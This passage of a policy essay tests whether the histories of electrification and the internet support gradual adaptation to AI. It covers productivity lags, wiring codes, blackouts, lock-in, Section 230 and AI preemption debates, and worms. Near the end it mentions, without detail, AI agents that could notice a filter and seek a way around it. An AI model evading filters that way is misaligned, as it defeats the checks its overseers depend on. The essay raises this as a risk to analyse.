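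Engineers understood the main advantage of electricity long before most factories benefited from it. By 1904 most observers expected unit drive to take over for nearly all large tools. It became the most common method only after the First World War, and an engineer at General Electric still recommended group drive for many purposes in 1926.

Devine's figures show how late the gains came. The two productivity columns are indexes in which 1879 equals 100.

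| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Manufacturing output per hour rose by 12 percent between 1909 and 1919 and by 72 percent in the following decade. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, also began to rise. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that total factor productivity in manufacturing (output relative to capital and labour together) grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades and then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, so the cause must have affected nearly all of manufacturing.

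Electricity fits that description, but so does a change in the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe stopped after 1914, and by the early 1920s hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. This gave employers a new reason to save labour, and they chose workers more carefully and kept them longer. David and Wright think the two changes reinforced each other. Estimates of electrification's share of the 1920s rise in manufacturing productivity range from a quarter to a half. At least half of the rise therefore had other causes, and without them the benefits of electricity might have looked more gradual.

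### Physical and organisational delay

Much of the delay in electrification had physical causes. Owners had steam engines, shafts and buildings that still worked, and they would have lost money by scrapping them early. A shoe factory in Maine used an electric motor to turn its old line shafts until 1962. Toolmakers had also designed their machines for belts and pulleys. In 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their products to unit drive, and machines designed specifically for it probably did not come into wide use until after the war.

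Electrification also depended on the supply of power. In 1909, 64 percent of the motor capacity in factories ran on electricity that manufacturers generated themselves. By 1919, 57 percent ran on electricity bought from utilities. Over that decade, utilities adopted steam turbines and alternating current, which they could transmit cheaply over long distances, and merged small local systems into regional ones. The regional companies attracted investment more easily once they had largely escaped regulation by town governments. David and Wright say electrification gained real momentum from 1914 to 1917, when the price of bought power fell substantially.

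Other delays were organisational. Until the 1890s most manufacturers saw electricity as a good way to bring power to a factory, and few saw it as a reason to rearrange the work inside. Those who did needed expert help, because the gains from unit drive did not come automatically. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering work free of charge. Electrified factories also needed reliable workers who could keep learning new routines, and American employers increasingly looked for them among people who had attended high school.

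Only the organisational delays clearly carry over to software. A law firm can start using a language model with the computers and internet connection it already has. AI needs new data centres, chips and power stations, and a shortage of any of these can hold it back. But a few large companies build them for everyone, so customers don't have to scrap working equipment, as mill owners were reluctant to do with their steam engines. Buyers of robots, however, may have to alter buildings and replace machinery before they can use them.

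The law firm may still gain little at first. If its staff use the model to write the same documents for the same meetings, the firm is like a factory that attached an electric motor to its old shaft. According to David and Wright, something similar happened in the 1980s, when companies bought general-purpose personal computers and often used them as terminals for an existing mainframe, the large central computer that the new machines were supposed to replace. People produced better-looking documents and more reports, but they seldom reorganised the work of a whole group. David and Wright compare this stage with group drive. The example is good evidence that organisations can be slow to change even when they don't have to alter their buildings.

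### What factory records add to David's account

David worked mostly from national figures for whole industries. Later researchers have compared individual factories and places, and their results suggest that gains came quickly where power was cheap.

Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, dispute the idea that reorganisation was the main obstacle. They used census records of manufacturing in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940 to compare industries that had needed a lot of mechanical power before electricity arrived with industries that had needed less. Electricity was cheaper in counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant. If it raised productivity quickly, the industries that needed more power should have made larger productivity gains relative to the others in those counties than elsewhere.

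Fiszbein and colleagues found that by 1900, being near a power plant raised output per worker by 4 percent more in an industry with high power needs (at the 75th percentile) than in one with low needs (at the 25th). The difference had grown to about 11 percent by 1920 and stayed there until 1940. When they ignored location and compared only industries across the country, as most earlier research had, they found no clear benefit until 1930, even though some places had gained decades earlier. Within about ten years of electricity's arrival, the industries that benefited were also using more capital per worker and a different mix of skills. Fiszbein and colleagues conclude that the main barrier was expensive or unavailable power.

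There are reasons not to accept their conclusion in full. Their map of hydroelectric plants dates from 1912, so it may include plants that were not yet running in 1900. When they used only 44 stations known to have existed in 1900, their results were much noisier, though they still found gains by 1920. The advantage also nearly tripled between 1900 and 1920, so even manufacturers with cheap power may have learned slowly.

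Evidence from individual factories partly supports both sides. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron 2025) uses state reports to follow 714 cotton mills in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, when the share using electricity rose from 5 to 83 percent. Mills that electrified increased their output per worker by about 10 percent relative to mills that did not. Because Damron followed the same mills over time, existing differences in management cannot easily explain the gain.

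He also compared mills that ran entirely on electricity with those that combined it with steam or water. The all-electric mills produced about 11 percent more per worker than mills without electricity, while the mixed mills produced only about 1 percent more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. This comparison is weaker, since all-electric mills may have differed in other ways, and the reports do not describe their floor plans. Still, the result is what one would expect if, as David argued, old equipment kept owners from getting the full benefit of electricity.

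The obstacles to electrifying mills were mostly physical or financial. In other industries, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity, and so were those owned by corporations, which could raise capital more easily. New mills had no investment in an old engine to protect, and the great majority of those that opened after 1915 started with electricity. Of the 136 that opened after 1919, only 19 did not use it. Three of those 19 had bought an existing factory, and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity.

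These studies suggest that physical obstacles largely determined when a factory electrified, while reorganisation affected how much it gained. Physical obstacles to adopting AI are much weaker. Electrification therefore supports a forecast that the economic benefits of AI will take time, but it gives much less support to a forecast that adoption will be slow. This matters for safety because people are exposed to a technology's faults from the day they start to use it, however slowly productivity grows. A mill with badly insulated wires, for example, could burn down long before its owner had worked out how to profit from electricity.

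Damron's new mills also suggest that established firms may not determine how quickly AI is adopted. A company founded today can organise itself around AI from the start, as a new mill could around electric motors. North Carolina's textile industry was younger than that of Massachusetts, and in 1929 its cotton mills bought 77 percent of their power as electricity, against 41 percent in Massachusetts. Countries caught up in the same way. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its manufacturers used electric power about as widely as American ones. David and Wright attribute this to the advantage of following, because a latecomer can copy a finished design without repeating the mistakes that led to it.

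In the cotton mills Damron studied, electrification raised the wages of the best-paid men and women by 3 to 5 percent but did not raise those of the lowest paid. Over a longer period, electricity also moved people between industries. *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation* (Gaggl, Gray and colleagues, 2019) attributes 28 percent of the increase in manufacturing's share of American employment between 1910 and 1940 to electricity, along with 16 percent of the decline in agriculture's share. Over thirty years, much of such a change can happen as young people choose different jobs from their parents, which is easier than retraining in middle age. If AI changed occupations in ten years, fewer people could adjust this way.

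Incrementalists who use the dynamo to forecast the pace of AI claim more than David and Wright, two of its leading historians, did. David and Wright thought it fair to conclude from electrification that people had been disappointed in computers too soon. But they denied that it showed how fast computers would spread, or even that a surge in productivity must follow, because both depended on decisions that companies and governments had yet to make.

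### Wires, fires and the first codes

Electricity also killed people, and how cities and insurers responded is a better test of gradual adaptation than the productivity record.

New York's overhead wires were the most notorious danger. By the 1880s telegraph, telephone and lighting companies had strung their wires along the same streets, often on the same poles. The arc lamps that lit the streets ran at up to several thousand volts. If a lighting wire sagged onto a telegraph wire, it could make that wire deadly several blocks away. In 1884 the state legislature ordered companies in its largest cities to bury their wires by November 1885, but much of the overhead network stayed up.

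On 11 October 1889 John Feeks, a lineman for the telegraph company Western Union, touched a wire of this kind near City Hall and died above a street full of people. The mayor ordered unsafe wires removed, but lighting companies obtained an injunction. A court lifted it, and in December city workmen began cutting down wires and poles. Commercial rivalry had added to the alarm. Edison, whose company sold low-voltage direct current through underground cables, used such deaths to campaign against the high-voltage alternating current of his competitor George Westinghouse. But the danger was real, and politicians had recognised it five years before the city enforced the remedy.

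Insurers led efforts to prevent fires caused by faulty wiring inside buildings. They paid for the damage, and investigators could often trace a fire to a particular wire or fitting. New York's fire insurers issued wiring rules in the early 1880s. Other bodies followed, and by 1895 the United States had five competing codes. Insurers had also brought the engineer William Merrill to Chicago to deal with the electrical risks of the 1893 World's Fair. In 1894 he opened a small testing laboratory there with their support, which became Underwriters Laboratories. Insurers, engineers and electrical companies agreed on a single set of rules, the first National Electrical Code, which appeared in 1897.

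The code came fifteen years after Edison began selling power, and it had legal force only where a city or state adopted it. That was a slow correction, but few people had electricity yet. Two years after the code appeared, 97 percent of American homes still had no electric light. If the fires had first appeared in 1899 and the remedy had again taken fifteen years, the electric share of factory power would have grown from under 5 percent to roughly 40 percent in the meantime. Electrification does support the incrementalist argument in that insurers and engineers learned from accidents while few people used the technology, and later users inherited the rules.

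Electricity also removed some older dangers. Belts that drove machinery on several floors had to pass through holes in the ceilings, which let fire spread between floors. Once wires replaced the belts, owners could close the holes, and many paid lower insurance premiums as a result. Anyone who judged the safety of electricity only by counting electrical accidents would have missed this benefit.

### What owners and cities could undo

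New York was able to cut down its wires in 1889 because it could manage without them. Gas still lit most of the city's buildings, and its factories mostly ran on steam. Losing a street's arc lamps was inconvenient, but people's livelihoods did not yet depend on electricity as they would forty years later.

Giving up electricity became harder as people reorganised around it. A factory owner who had put a motor on an old line shaft could bring back the steam engine, but one who had built a long, single-storey factory for unit drive had no shafts to connect it to. Henry Ford, whose assembly lines relied on electric motors, wrote that "modern industry could not be carried on with the belt and line shaft". By the time electricity brought its largest gains, giving it up was hardly possible. The accidents of the 1880s happened while withdrawal was still easy, but accidents with another technology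 may come after people have reorganised around it.

Poor or outdated choices within the electrical system lasted even longer. Edison's direct current was hard to transmit over long distances, and alternating current had largely replaced it by the early twentieth century. But customers in Manhattan owned lifts and other equipment that ran on direct current, and replacing it was expensive. The utility Consolidated Edison shut off its last direct-current service in November 2007, 125 years after Edison opened his first station there. This is a clear case of lock-in, in which a practice persists because too much depends on it.

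The early split between direct and alternating current did little harm, because engineers could convert one into the other. Where conversion is expensive, lock-in can do more damage. In the 1890s Tokyo bought German generators that produced current at 50 cycles a second, while Osaka bought American ones that ran at 60, and eastern and western Japan have used different frequencies ever since. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 shut down power stations in the east, the converters between the two systems could carry only about one gigawatt, far less than the east had lost. People in and around Tokyo had rolling blackouts while western Japan had power it could not send. The choice of generators would hardly have seemed worth a national debate in the 1890s, and by the time it mattered both halves of the country had built their power systems around it.

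A developer's choice of data format for an AI system could become permanent in the same unremarkable way. The history of electricity is mildly encouraging here, since adapters kept most of the old choices tolerable. Adapters would help less if the fault lay in the AI system's behaviour, because people would then need to replace the system itself.

### Why a fuse works

A fuse is a metal strip that melts and breaks the circuit when too much current passes through it. This is enough because a faulty circuit is passive and does not adapt to get around the fuse. For the same reason, Merrill's laboratory could overload a sample cable and expect others of the same design to respond the same way. The whole system of codes and certification relied on this passivity, which nobody needed to mention because every electrical product had it.

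Most electrical faults are also local. A bad connection can burn down a house and perhaps its neighbours, but it doesn't damage the wiring in other cities. The nearest exception is a cascading blackout. When a transmission line carries too much current, a protective relay disconnects it. The power then flows through the remaining lines and may overload them, causing their relays to disconnect them too. This can black out a region in minutes even when every relay works as designed.

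On 9 November 1965 a relay near Niagara Falls disconnected a line that could safely have carried more power. Engineers had chosen the relay's setting in 1963, when loads were lighter. The failure spread, and about 30 million people in Ontario and the northeastern United States lost power, some for thirteen hours. In 1968 the industry founded a council to improve reliability, but its standards were voluntary. On 14 August 2003 overloaded lines in Ohio sagged into trees, while a software fault had disabled the alarms in the local utility's control room. About 50 million people lost power. In 2005 Congress passed a law allowing compulsory standards, which took effect in 2007.

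| Hazard | Starting point | Remedy | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead wires in New York | State orders wires underground, 1884 | City cuts wires down, 1889 | 5 |
| Fires from faulty wiring | Edison begins selling power, 1882 | First National Electrical Code, 1897 | 15 |
| Cascading blackouts in the United States | Northeast blackout, 1965 | Compulsory reliability standards, 2007 | 42 |

The starting points are not strictly comparable, and the New York figure would be longer if it began with the first dangerous wire. The contrast with blackouts is still striking, because investigators had traced the 1965 failure to the relay within days. Getting hundreds of separate companies to accept binding rules for their shared grid took much longer. An insurer could make a shop owner bear the risk of bad wiring by refusing coverage, but when a utility neglected its trees, most of the losses fell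 on other utilities' customers. Better rules for overloaded lines also did not address every kind of cascade. On 28 April 2025, excessive voltage spread through the Spanish grid and blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal.

Blackouts show that a technology can fail on a vast scale without having any intentions. A flaw in an AI model that thousands of companies use could do the same, and the grid is a useful precedent for that danger, though a fairly discouraging one given the 42 years. But a cascading blackout follows physical laws that engineers can simulate beforehand, and it stops once the lines lose power. Crews, who face no resistance from the grid, can then restart the power stations one at a time, usually within hours or days.

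### Electricity and the three conditions

Electrification is strong evidence that organisations need years to get the full benefit of a general-purpose technology. But it only weakly suggests that they will be slow to start using one that requires no new buildings or connection to a distant power plant. Incrementalists whose argument depends on slow adoption of AI need to support it with data on AI adoption.

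The history of electrification suggests that society can reverse its mistakes with a new technology, at least early on. People corrected the most dangerous practices while they could still do without electricity, and later they used adapters to work around poor choices they had kept. Electrification offers no example of a society that came to depend on the technology, then discovered a grave fault in it and gave it up.

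On agentic failure, electricity is silent, because even its largest blackouts involved no system that acted towards goals of its own.

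## The internet and the light regulation of the 1990s

Incrementalists claim that the internet spread slowly enough for people to adjust, and that it flourished because the American government regulated it lightly. Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on the first claim, while politicians usually cite the second. The claims need separate tests, because the public came online slowly while the government ran the network and quickly after the government gave up control.

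### From four computers to half of American homes

ARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, paid for the ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew. The ARPANET carried its first message in October 1969 and linked four research sites by the end of that year. For two decades nearly all its users worked or studied at universities, military bases and military contractors. From the mid-1980s the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, ran the main long-distance network and barred most commercial traffic from it. The NSF relaxed this rule in the early 1990s and closed its network in April 1995, by which time private companies could carry the traffic.

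Households then came online quickly. Census Bureau surveys found that 18 percent of American households had internet access in 1997, 42 percent in 2000 and just over 50 percent in September 2001. Access reached a majority of households 32 years after the first message but only about six years after the NSF closed its network. The longer figure overstates the time society had to adjust, since it includes a quarter of a century in which most people had no way to use the internet, partly because of a government rule.

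The network had long been growing fast. Mark Lottor, an engineer who surveyed the computers connected to it, counted 213 in August 1981 and about 9.5 million in January 1996, which means the number doubled about every eleven months on average. At that rate, a fault that took five years to correct would have been present on roughly forty times as many computers by the end of that time. Few people outside universities noticed the growth in the 1980s because the network had started so small.

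Much of the remaining delay came from a lack of equipment. In 1997 only 37 percent of American households owned a computer, and about half of those were online. By 2001, 56 percent owned one, and nine in ten of those were online. People who had the equipment adopted the internet within a few years, much as cotton mills adopted electric motors once they could get the power and the capital. The internet is therefore a poor guide to how fast people will adopt a technology that runs on machines they already own.

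Intensity of use rose more slowly than home access, which supports the incrementalists' argument. For several years, people had the internet at home without using it all day. Most households online in 2001 still used dial-up, and Pew Research Center surveys show that broadband reached half of American adults only in about 2007.

Productivity is harder to interpret. Output per hour in American business grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995 and by about 3 percent a year over the next decade, which resembles the surge that followed electrification. But the acceleration began when few companies had a website. The economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated in 2000 that information technology accounted for about two thirds of the acceleration, and they counted the manufacture of faster computers and chips as well as their use. Growth slowed in the mid-2000s, just as broadband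 and smartphones were spreading. Computers plausibly took a long time to produce economic benefits, but the internet's own delay is hard to date and may not have ended in a large surge.

### Section 230 and the 1997 Framework

The light regulation that politicians now praise consisted mainly of one statutory provision and one policy paper. The provision, Section 230, was part of the Telecommunications Act that President Bill Clinton signed in February 1996. A year earlier, in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a New York court had held that an online service could be liable as a publisher for its users' posts because it moderated them. The ruling made it legally safer for a service to never look at its users' posts than to try to remove the worst ones.

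Congress responded with two protections. A platform is not legally the publisher of what other people post on it, and it does not become liable by removing material in good faith. The protections have exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property. In 1997 a federal appeals court decided in *Zeran v. America Online* that the immunity applied even when a company knew about a harmful post and left it up. Under older law, a distributor such as a bookshop could be liable once it knew what it was selling. According to *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (Carson, 2026), later courts extended the immunity to algorithms that promote posts and to product design. Carson, a former congressman, runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation.

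Internet regulation was light in the 1990s partly because the Supreme Court overruled Congress. The 1996 Act made it a crime to make indecent material available to minors online, but the Court struck down that part in June 1997 because it violated freedom of speech.

Five days after that decision, the White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. It argued that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid undue restrictions, aiming for simple and predictable rules where they had to act. The White House's *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents* (1997) records Clinton's order to federal agencies to follow these principles and encourage industry to regulate itself. The White House (1998) used the phrase "light touch" in a joint statement with Australia.

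Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act in 1998, which barred states from taxing internet access or imposing special taxes on online sales. The ban was supposed to last three years, but Congress kept extending it and made it permanent in 2016.

### How politicians apply the precedent to AI

Thierer (2024), the critic of technopanics, told a House committee in March 2024 that the United States had let digital technologies be "born free" and then dealt with problems through flexible responses. This argument links incrementalism to a policy of light regulation. In 2025, members of Congress tried to make that policy law by preempting (overriding) state AI laws.

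Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, explains in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025) that on 13 May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. A Senate version tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband.

Eight days later, witnesses drew directly on 1990s internet policy at a subcommittee hearing, transcribed in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026). Thierer said that a moratorium would give innovators "breathing space" and cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act as a model. Marc Bhargava, a venture capitalist, credited the 1996 Act with the national framework that let the internet grow, and reminded members that the work had begun in their subcommittee.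 He also warned that having no guardrails at all could do real harm.

The tax law is a weak precedent for the AI moratorium the committee had approved. It stopped states from collecting certain taxes, but they could still prosecute online fraud and write rules for online businesses. The moratorium would have suspended many state rules on AI. Thierer replied that laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection already covered AI, and that states could still pass laws that treated all technologies alike. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, answered that such laws leave people to sue after the damage is done, and that courts cannot remedy some kinds of harm. One of her examples was an automated system in Michigan that falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud.

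Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then proposed a five-year moratorium as a compromise. Cantwell called it "Section 230 on steroids", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) treats the vote as a clear rejection but sees continuing pressure to centralise authority.

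That pressure continued in November 2025, when House Republicans considered attaching preemption to the annual defence bill, as the Center for American Progress' *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption* (2025) describes. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules can displace conflicting state ones. None of these steps is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out, and the privacy group EPIC disputes that a president or an agency can override state law at all.

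Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has used the precedent most fully. In remarks about his AI framework, which he released in September 2025, he said that Clinton had signed an order for a light touch while Europe chose "heavy-handed" prior approval. He said the two economies were about the same size in 1993 and the American one is now more than 50 percent larger, a gap he attributed to technology and shale gas (the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*). His first bill, the SANDBOX Act, would let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules.

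The bill that had advanced furthest by late 2026 is less hands-off than this history might suggest. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, first drafted a bill that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers of the largest AI models. The July version, summarized in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. In exchange, large developers would have to publish safety plans, submit to annual audits and report serious incidents. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

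In November 2026 Trahan called instead for a federal minimum that would let states keep stricter laws. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). A blanket moratorium therefore looks unlikely for now, though a narrower federal standard may still pass.

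### Did restraint make the internet flourish?

Cruz's comparison with Europe is the most concrete evidence that politicians offer, but it has serious problems. The European Union's main law on online services, passed in 2000, barred member states from requiring prior approval for them. It also shielded companies that host users' posts from liability until they learned of illegal material. Europe's strict privacy regulation took effect only in 2018, when Google, Amazon and Facebook already dominated their markets. European companies also faced many languages, separate national markets and less venture capital. The gap between the American and European economies depends heavily on exchange rates and on Britain's departure from the EU, and it is much smaller after adjusting for prices.

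The case that Section 230 mattered is stronger. Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer who now works at Stanford, told senators in March 2026 about Veoh, a video site much like YouTube. Veoh won a copyright lawsuit over its users' uploads but went bankrupt in the process. Section 230 does not cover copyright, so the case gives some idea of what small companies might have suffered if lawsuits over other posts had been as easy to bring. Keller said that the law had struck a useful balance and that she had not yet seen a better one (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*).

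Critics object that the government did much more than regulate lightly. It paid for the ARPANET and the NSF's network, and the White House acknowledged in the 1997 Framework that public money had financed the internet's early development. Asad Ramzanali, a technology policy researcher at Vanderbilt University, told the House that public research also supported advanced chips, GPS and smartphones, and that earlier policies to promote competition had let today's large technology companies grow (Ramzanali (2025), in *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*).

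Telephone regulation was at least as important. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required AT&T, which then ran most of the American telephone system, to let customers attach other companies' equipment to its lines. Without that decision, AT&T could have decided who sold modems. Telephone companies had to connect calls to any internet provider. Most Americans paid a flat rate for local calls, so an evening online cost no more than a short call, while many Europeans paid by the minute. An antitrust case broke up AT&T in 1984, which increased competition in long-distance lines. Even the 1996 Act was strict with incumbents. *Beyond Preemption*, published by a16z, the venture capital firm that Andreessen co-founded, describes the Act's "big bargain", under which local telephone companies could enter new businesses but had to open their networks to rivals on fair terms.

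Defenders of light regulation can reasonably reply that regulators controlled the telephone companies so that newcomers would not need the companies' permission, and that in 1980 the FCC formally decided not to regulate computer services that ran over telephone lines. Public funding alone also cannot explain the boom, since 25 years of it had produced a network for researchers. In France, by comparison, the state telephone company began giving away terminals for Minitel in the early 1980s, and millions of people used the network to check train times and their bank accounts before the web existed. Minitel spread quickly, but a single organisation controlled its design, and it changed little before it closed in 2012.

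Both sides can be right about the parts of the system they describe. New services needed almost nobody's permission, and the owners of the wires had to serve everyone. If that combination explains the internet's success, an incrementalist who wants to repeat it should support few restrictions on companies that build products with AI and firm duties on whoever controls the equipment those companies depend on. Ramzanali points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google take two thirds of cloud computing revenue and also design chips and develop AI models. He agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI is a normal technology, and concludes that it needs normal regulation, as the railways did.

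The 1990s also provide little evidence about safety. Officials then worried mostly about monopoly, censorship, fraud and pornography. A policy that worked well for competition and free speech might be unsuitable for a product that can itself do serious damage.

### A law that proved hard to correct

Carson calls Section 230 a "meta-law", a law that settles who will govern an industry before anyone knows what the industry will do. He says 7 percent of Americans had internet access in 1996, though some surveys found more. Google did not exist yet, and Facebook was eight years away. Carson argues that an industry's first meta-law is often its last major one, because the companies that grow up under it have the power to resist changes.

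The record mostly supports him. Congress first narrowed Section 230 significantly in 2018, when it removed protection for some cases of sex trafficking. At the hearing in March 2026, senators of both parties wanted further changes but did not agree on any. Cruz praised the light touch of 1996 and complained that "Big Tech has now become the new gatekeeper", but he opposed full repeal because he expected platforms to remove even more speech to protect themselves. Courts have moved faster than Congress. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* describes recent rulings that avoid the immunity by treating harmful design as a defective product, many of them involving children and social media.

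This is a problem for the usual incrementalist advice to start with light rules and tighten them later, because tightening requires a majority, which becomes harder to assemble as the industry grows. Keller's position suggests a less gloomy explanation, that Congress has left the law alone because most proposed replacements are worse. Even if that is true, a legislature that cannot agree on a better rule for thirty years is slow to correct its mistakes.

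AI companies do not start with the same protection. *Be It Enacted*, a post in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that ordinary liability law already applies to AI in a way that it never did to internet platforms. Carson likewise thinks Section 230 does not cover what a chatbot writes, because the company that trained the model helped to create the text. He wants Congress to say so before a court decides otherwise. He would accept preemption if a real federal system replaced the state laws, such as one with outside audits and compulsory insurance. The FRONTIER Act partly meets that condition, but the 2025 moratorium did not.

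### Protocols nobody could replace

The internet's protocols, the technical rules that let computers exchange data, are a clearer test of reversibility than its laws because nearly everyone agreed that some of the protocols were faulty. Designers wrote the early ones for a small community whose members largely trusted one another. David Clark, one of the internet's architects, listed the designers' priorities in a 1988 paper. Continuing to work after losing part of the network ranked near the top, and accountability for who used it ranked last.

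Email shows how long it can take to fix a security flaw once a technology is widely used. Under the 1982 standard, a sender could put any address in the "from" line, and the receiving computer had no way to check it. This was convenient for colleagues, but criminals later took advantage of it. Engineers could not replace email, since a new system would have been useless until most people's correspondents had it too, so they added checks to the existing one. Between 2006 and 2015 they published three standards that let a receiving computer test whether a message came from the organisation it named. Many senders ignored them until Google and Yahoo began to require them from bulk senders in February 2024, 42 years after the original standard.

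Networks also direct data using each other's announcements of which addresses they can reach, and for decades they accepted these announcements without checking them. In February 2008 Pakistan's telecommunications company tried to block YouTube inside the country. Its announcement spread to networks abroad, and for about two hours much of the world's YouTube traffic went to Pakistan and got no further. Engineers published the framework for a system of signed certificates in 2012, and by May 2024 owners had registered certificates for just over half of the routes. These certificates solve only part of the problem, because they confirm who owns an address but not the path that data will take to reach it.

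The supply of internet addresses is the most instructive case. Every device needs a numerical address to receive data. IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol that the ARPANET adopted in 1983, uses 32 binary digits, which gives 2^32 or about 4.3 billion addresses. That seemed ample for an experiment. By the early 1990s engineers could see that these addresses would run out, and in December 1995 they published IPv6, which uses 128 digits and provides enough addresses for any foreseeable use. The central pool of IPv4 addresses ran out in February 2011. By 2025, thirty years after IPv6 was published, almost half of Google's visitors used it.

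A computer that uses only IPv6 cannot communicate directly with one that uses only IPv4. A company that switched early still had to keep the old system running, so it paid for both and gained very little until others switched. Most companies found it cheaper to let many devices share one IPv4 address, which eased the address shortage and removed much of the pressure to fix it.

Engineers had made a similar change once before. ARPANET's managers announced that every computer would have to switch from the original protocol to a new one on 1 January 1983, and in 1982 they briefly turned off the old protocol to warn anyone who was not ready. The network had only a few hundred computers and one organisation paid for it. Nearly all of the computers had switched within months of the deadline, and the whole change took about two years. The later change, on a much larger network with no single owner,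 was only about half finished after thirty years.

This lock-in happened without a bad actor or any mistake that looked serious at the time. It also supports the incrementalists in one respect, because people managed to work around faults they could not remove, and the burden was tolerable. The internet kept working when the addresses ran out, and spam filters kept email usable. These workarounds were possible because the faults stayed the same while engineers worked on them.

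### Programs that spread by themselves

Internet worms are a partial precedent for a technology that acts on its own, and electricity offers none. A worm is a program that copies itself between computers without anyone having to open or forward it.

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the first worm to cause widespread disruption on the internet. A design mistake made it infect the same computers repeatedly until they could do nothing else, though it destroyed no files. By a rough estimate, it reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then online. Researchers at Berkeley and MIT analyzed the program and circulated fixes within about a day, although some institutions stayed disconnected longer. Morris said he had not meant to do damage, and a court sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine.

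Slammer appeared on 25 January 2003 and attacked computers that ran certain Microsoft database software. In *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), David Moore and colleagues reconstructed its spread from records of network traffic. The worm infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first. At that rate, the worm would have spread from one machine to 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes, but its copies filled the network's capacity and slowed it down. The worm carried no instructions to damage anything, but the congestion disabled cash machines and led to cancelled flights.

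NotPetya did far more harm. In June 2017 attackers distributed it through an update to accounting software that many companies in Ukraine used. The American and British governments later blamed the Russian military. It permanently scrambled victims' data and spread to companies in more than 60 countries, including Russia. *Wired* reported in 2018 that the White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. The drug company Merck lost about $870 million and the delivery company FedEx about $400 million. Maersk, a Danish shipping company, had to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. It could restore its central user directory only because one copy had survived on a server in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline before the attack.

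| Program | Spread | Reach | Fix available before the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Hours | About 6,000 computers, by a rough estimate | Not for most sites |
| Slammer, 2003 | Minutes | At least 75,000 computers | Yes, for six months |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Hours | Companies in more than 60 countries | For part of it, for three months |

Six months before Slammer spread, Microsoft published a patch for the flaw the worm used. It also patched a flaw that NotPetya used, three months before that attack. Many organisations had not installed the patches. The time needed to correct a problem therefore includes the time people take to adopt the remedy, which can be as slow as the adoption of any other product. Once Slammer was spreading, nobody had time to react, so only existing precautions could help. This is a good argument for resilience, but it rules out the form of gradual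 adaptation in which people respond only after the harm occurs.

Like agentic failures, worms spread and do damage with no person directing each step. The Morris worm went beyond what its author intended, and NotPetya probably hit more countries than its creators were targeting. But each program used only a short list of methods that a person had written, and it used them whether they worked or not. Slammer had only one method. When network operators blocked the type of traffic it used, every copy kept sending the same message into the same filter, and an attacker would have had to write a new worm to get around it.

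Recent incidents with AI agents are more directly relevant than any worm to programs that could notice a filter and look for a way around it. But worms do show that even software far too simple to have goals can cause harm across borders faster than any person can respond.

The attacks led to new institutions and security practices. Within weeks of the Morris worm, DARPA funded a team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to security emergencies, and similar teams formed an international association in 1990. After Slammer and another worm in 2003, Microsoft moved to a fixed monthly schedule for patches, and in 2004 it turned on the Windows firewall by default. These improvements came through the kind of step-by-step learning that incrementalists describe, but they did not prevent NotPetya.

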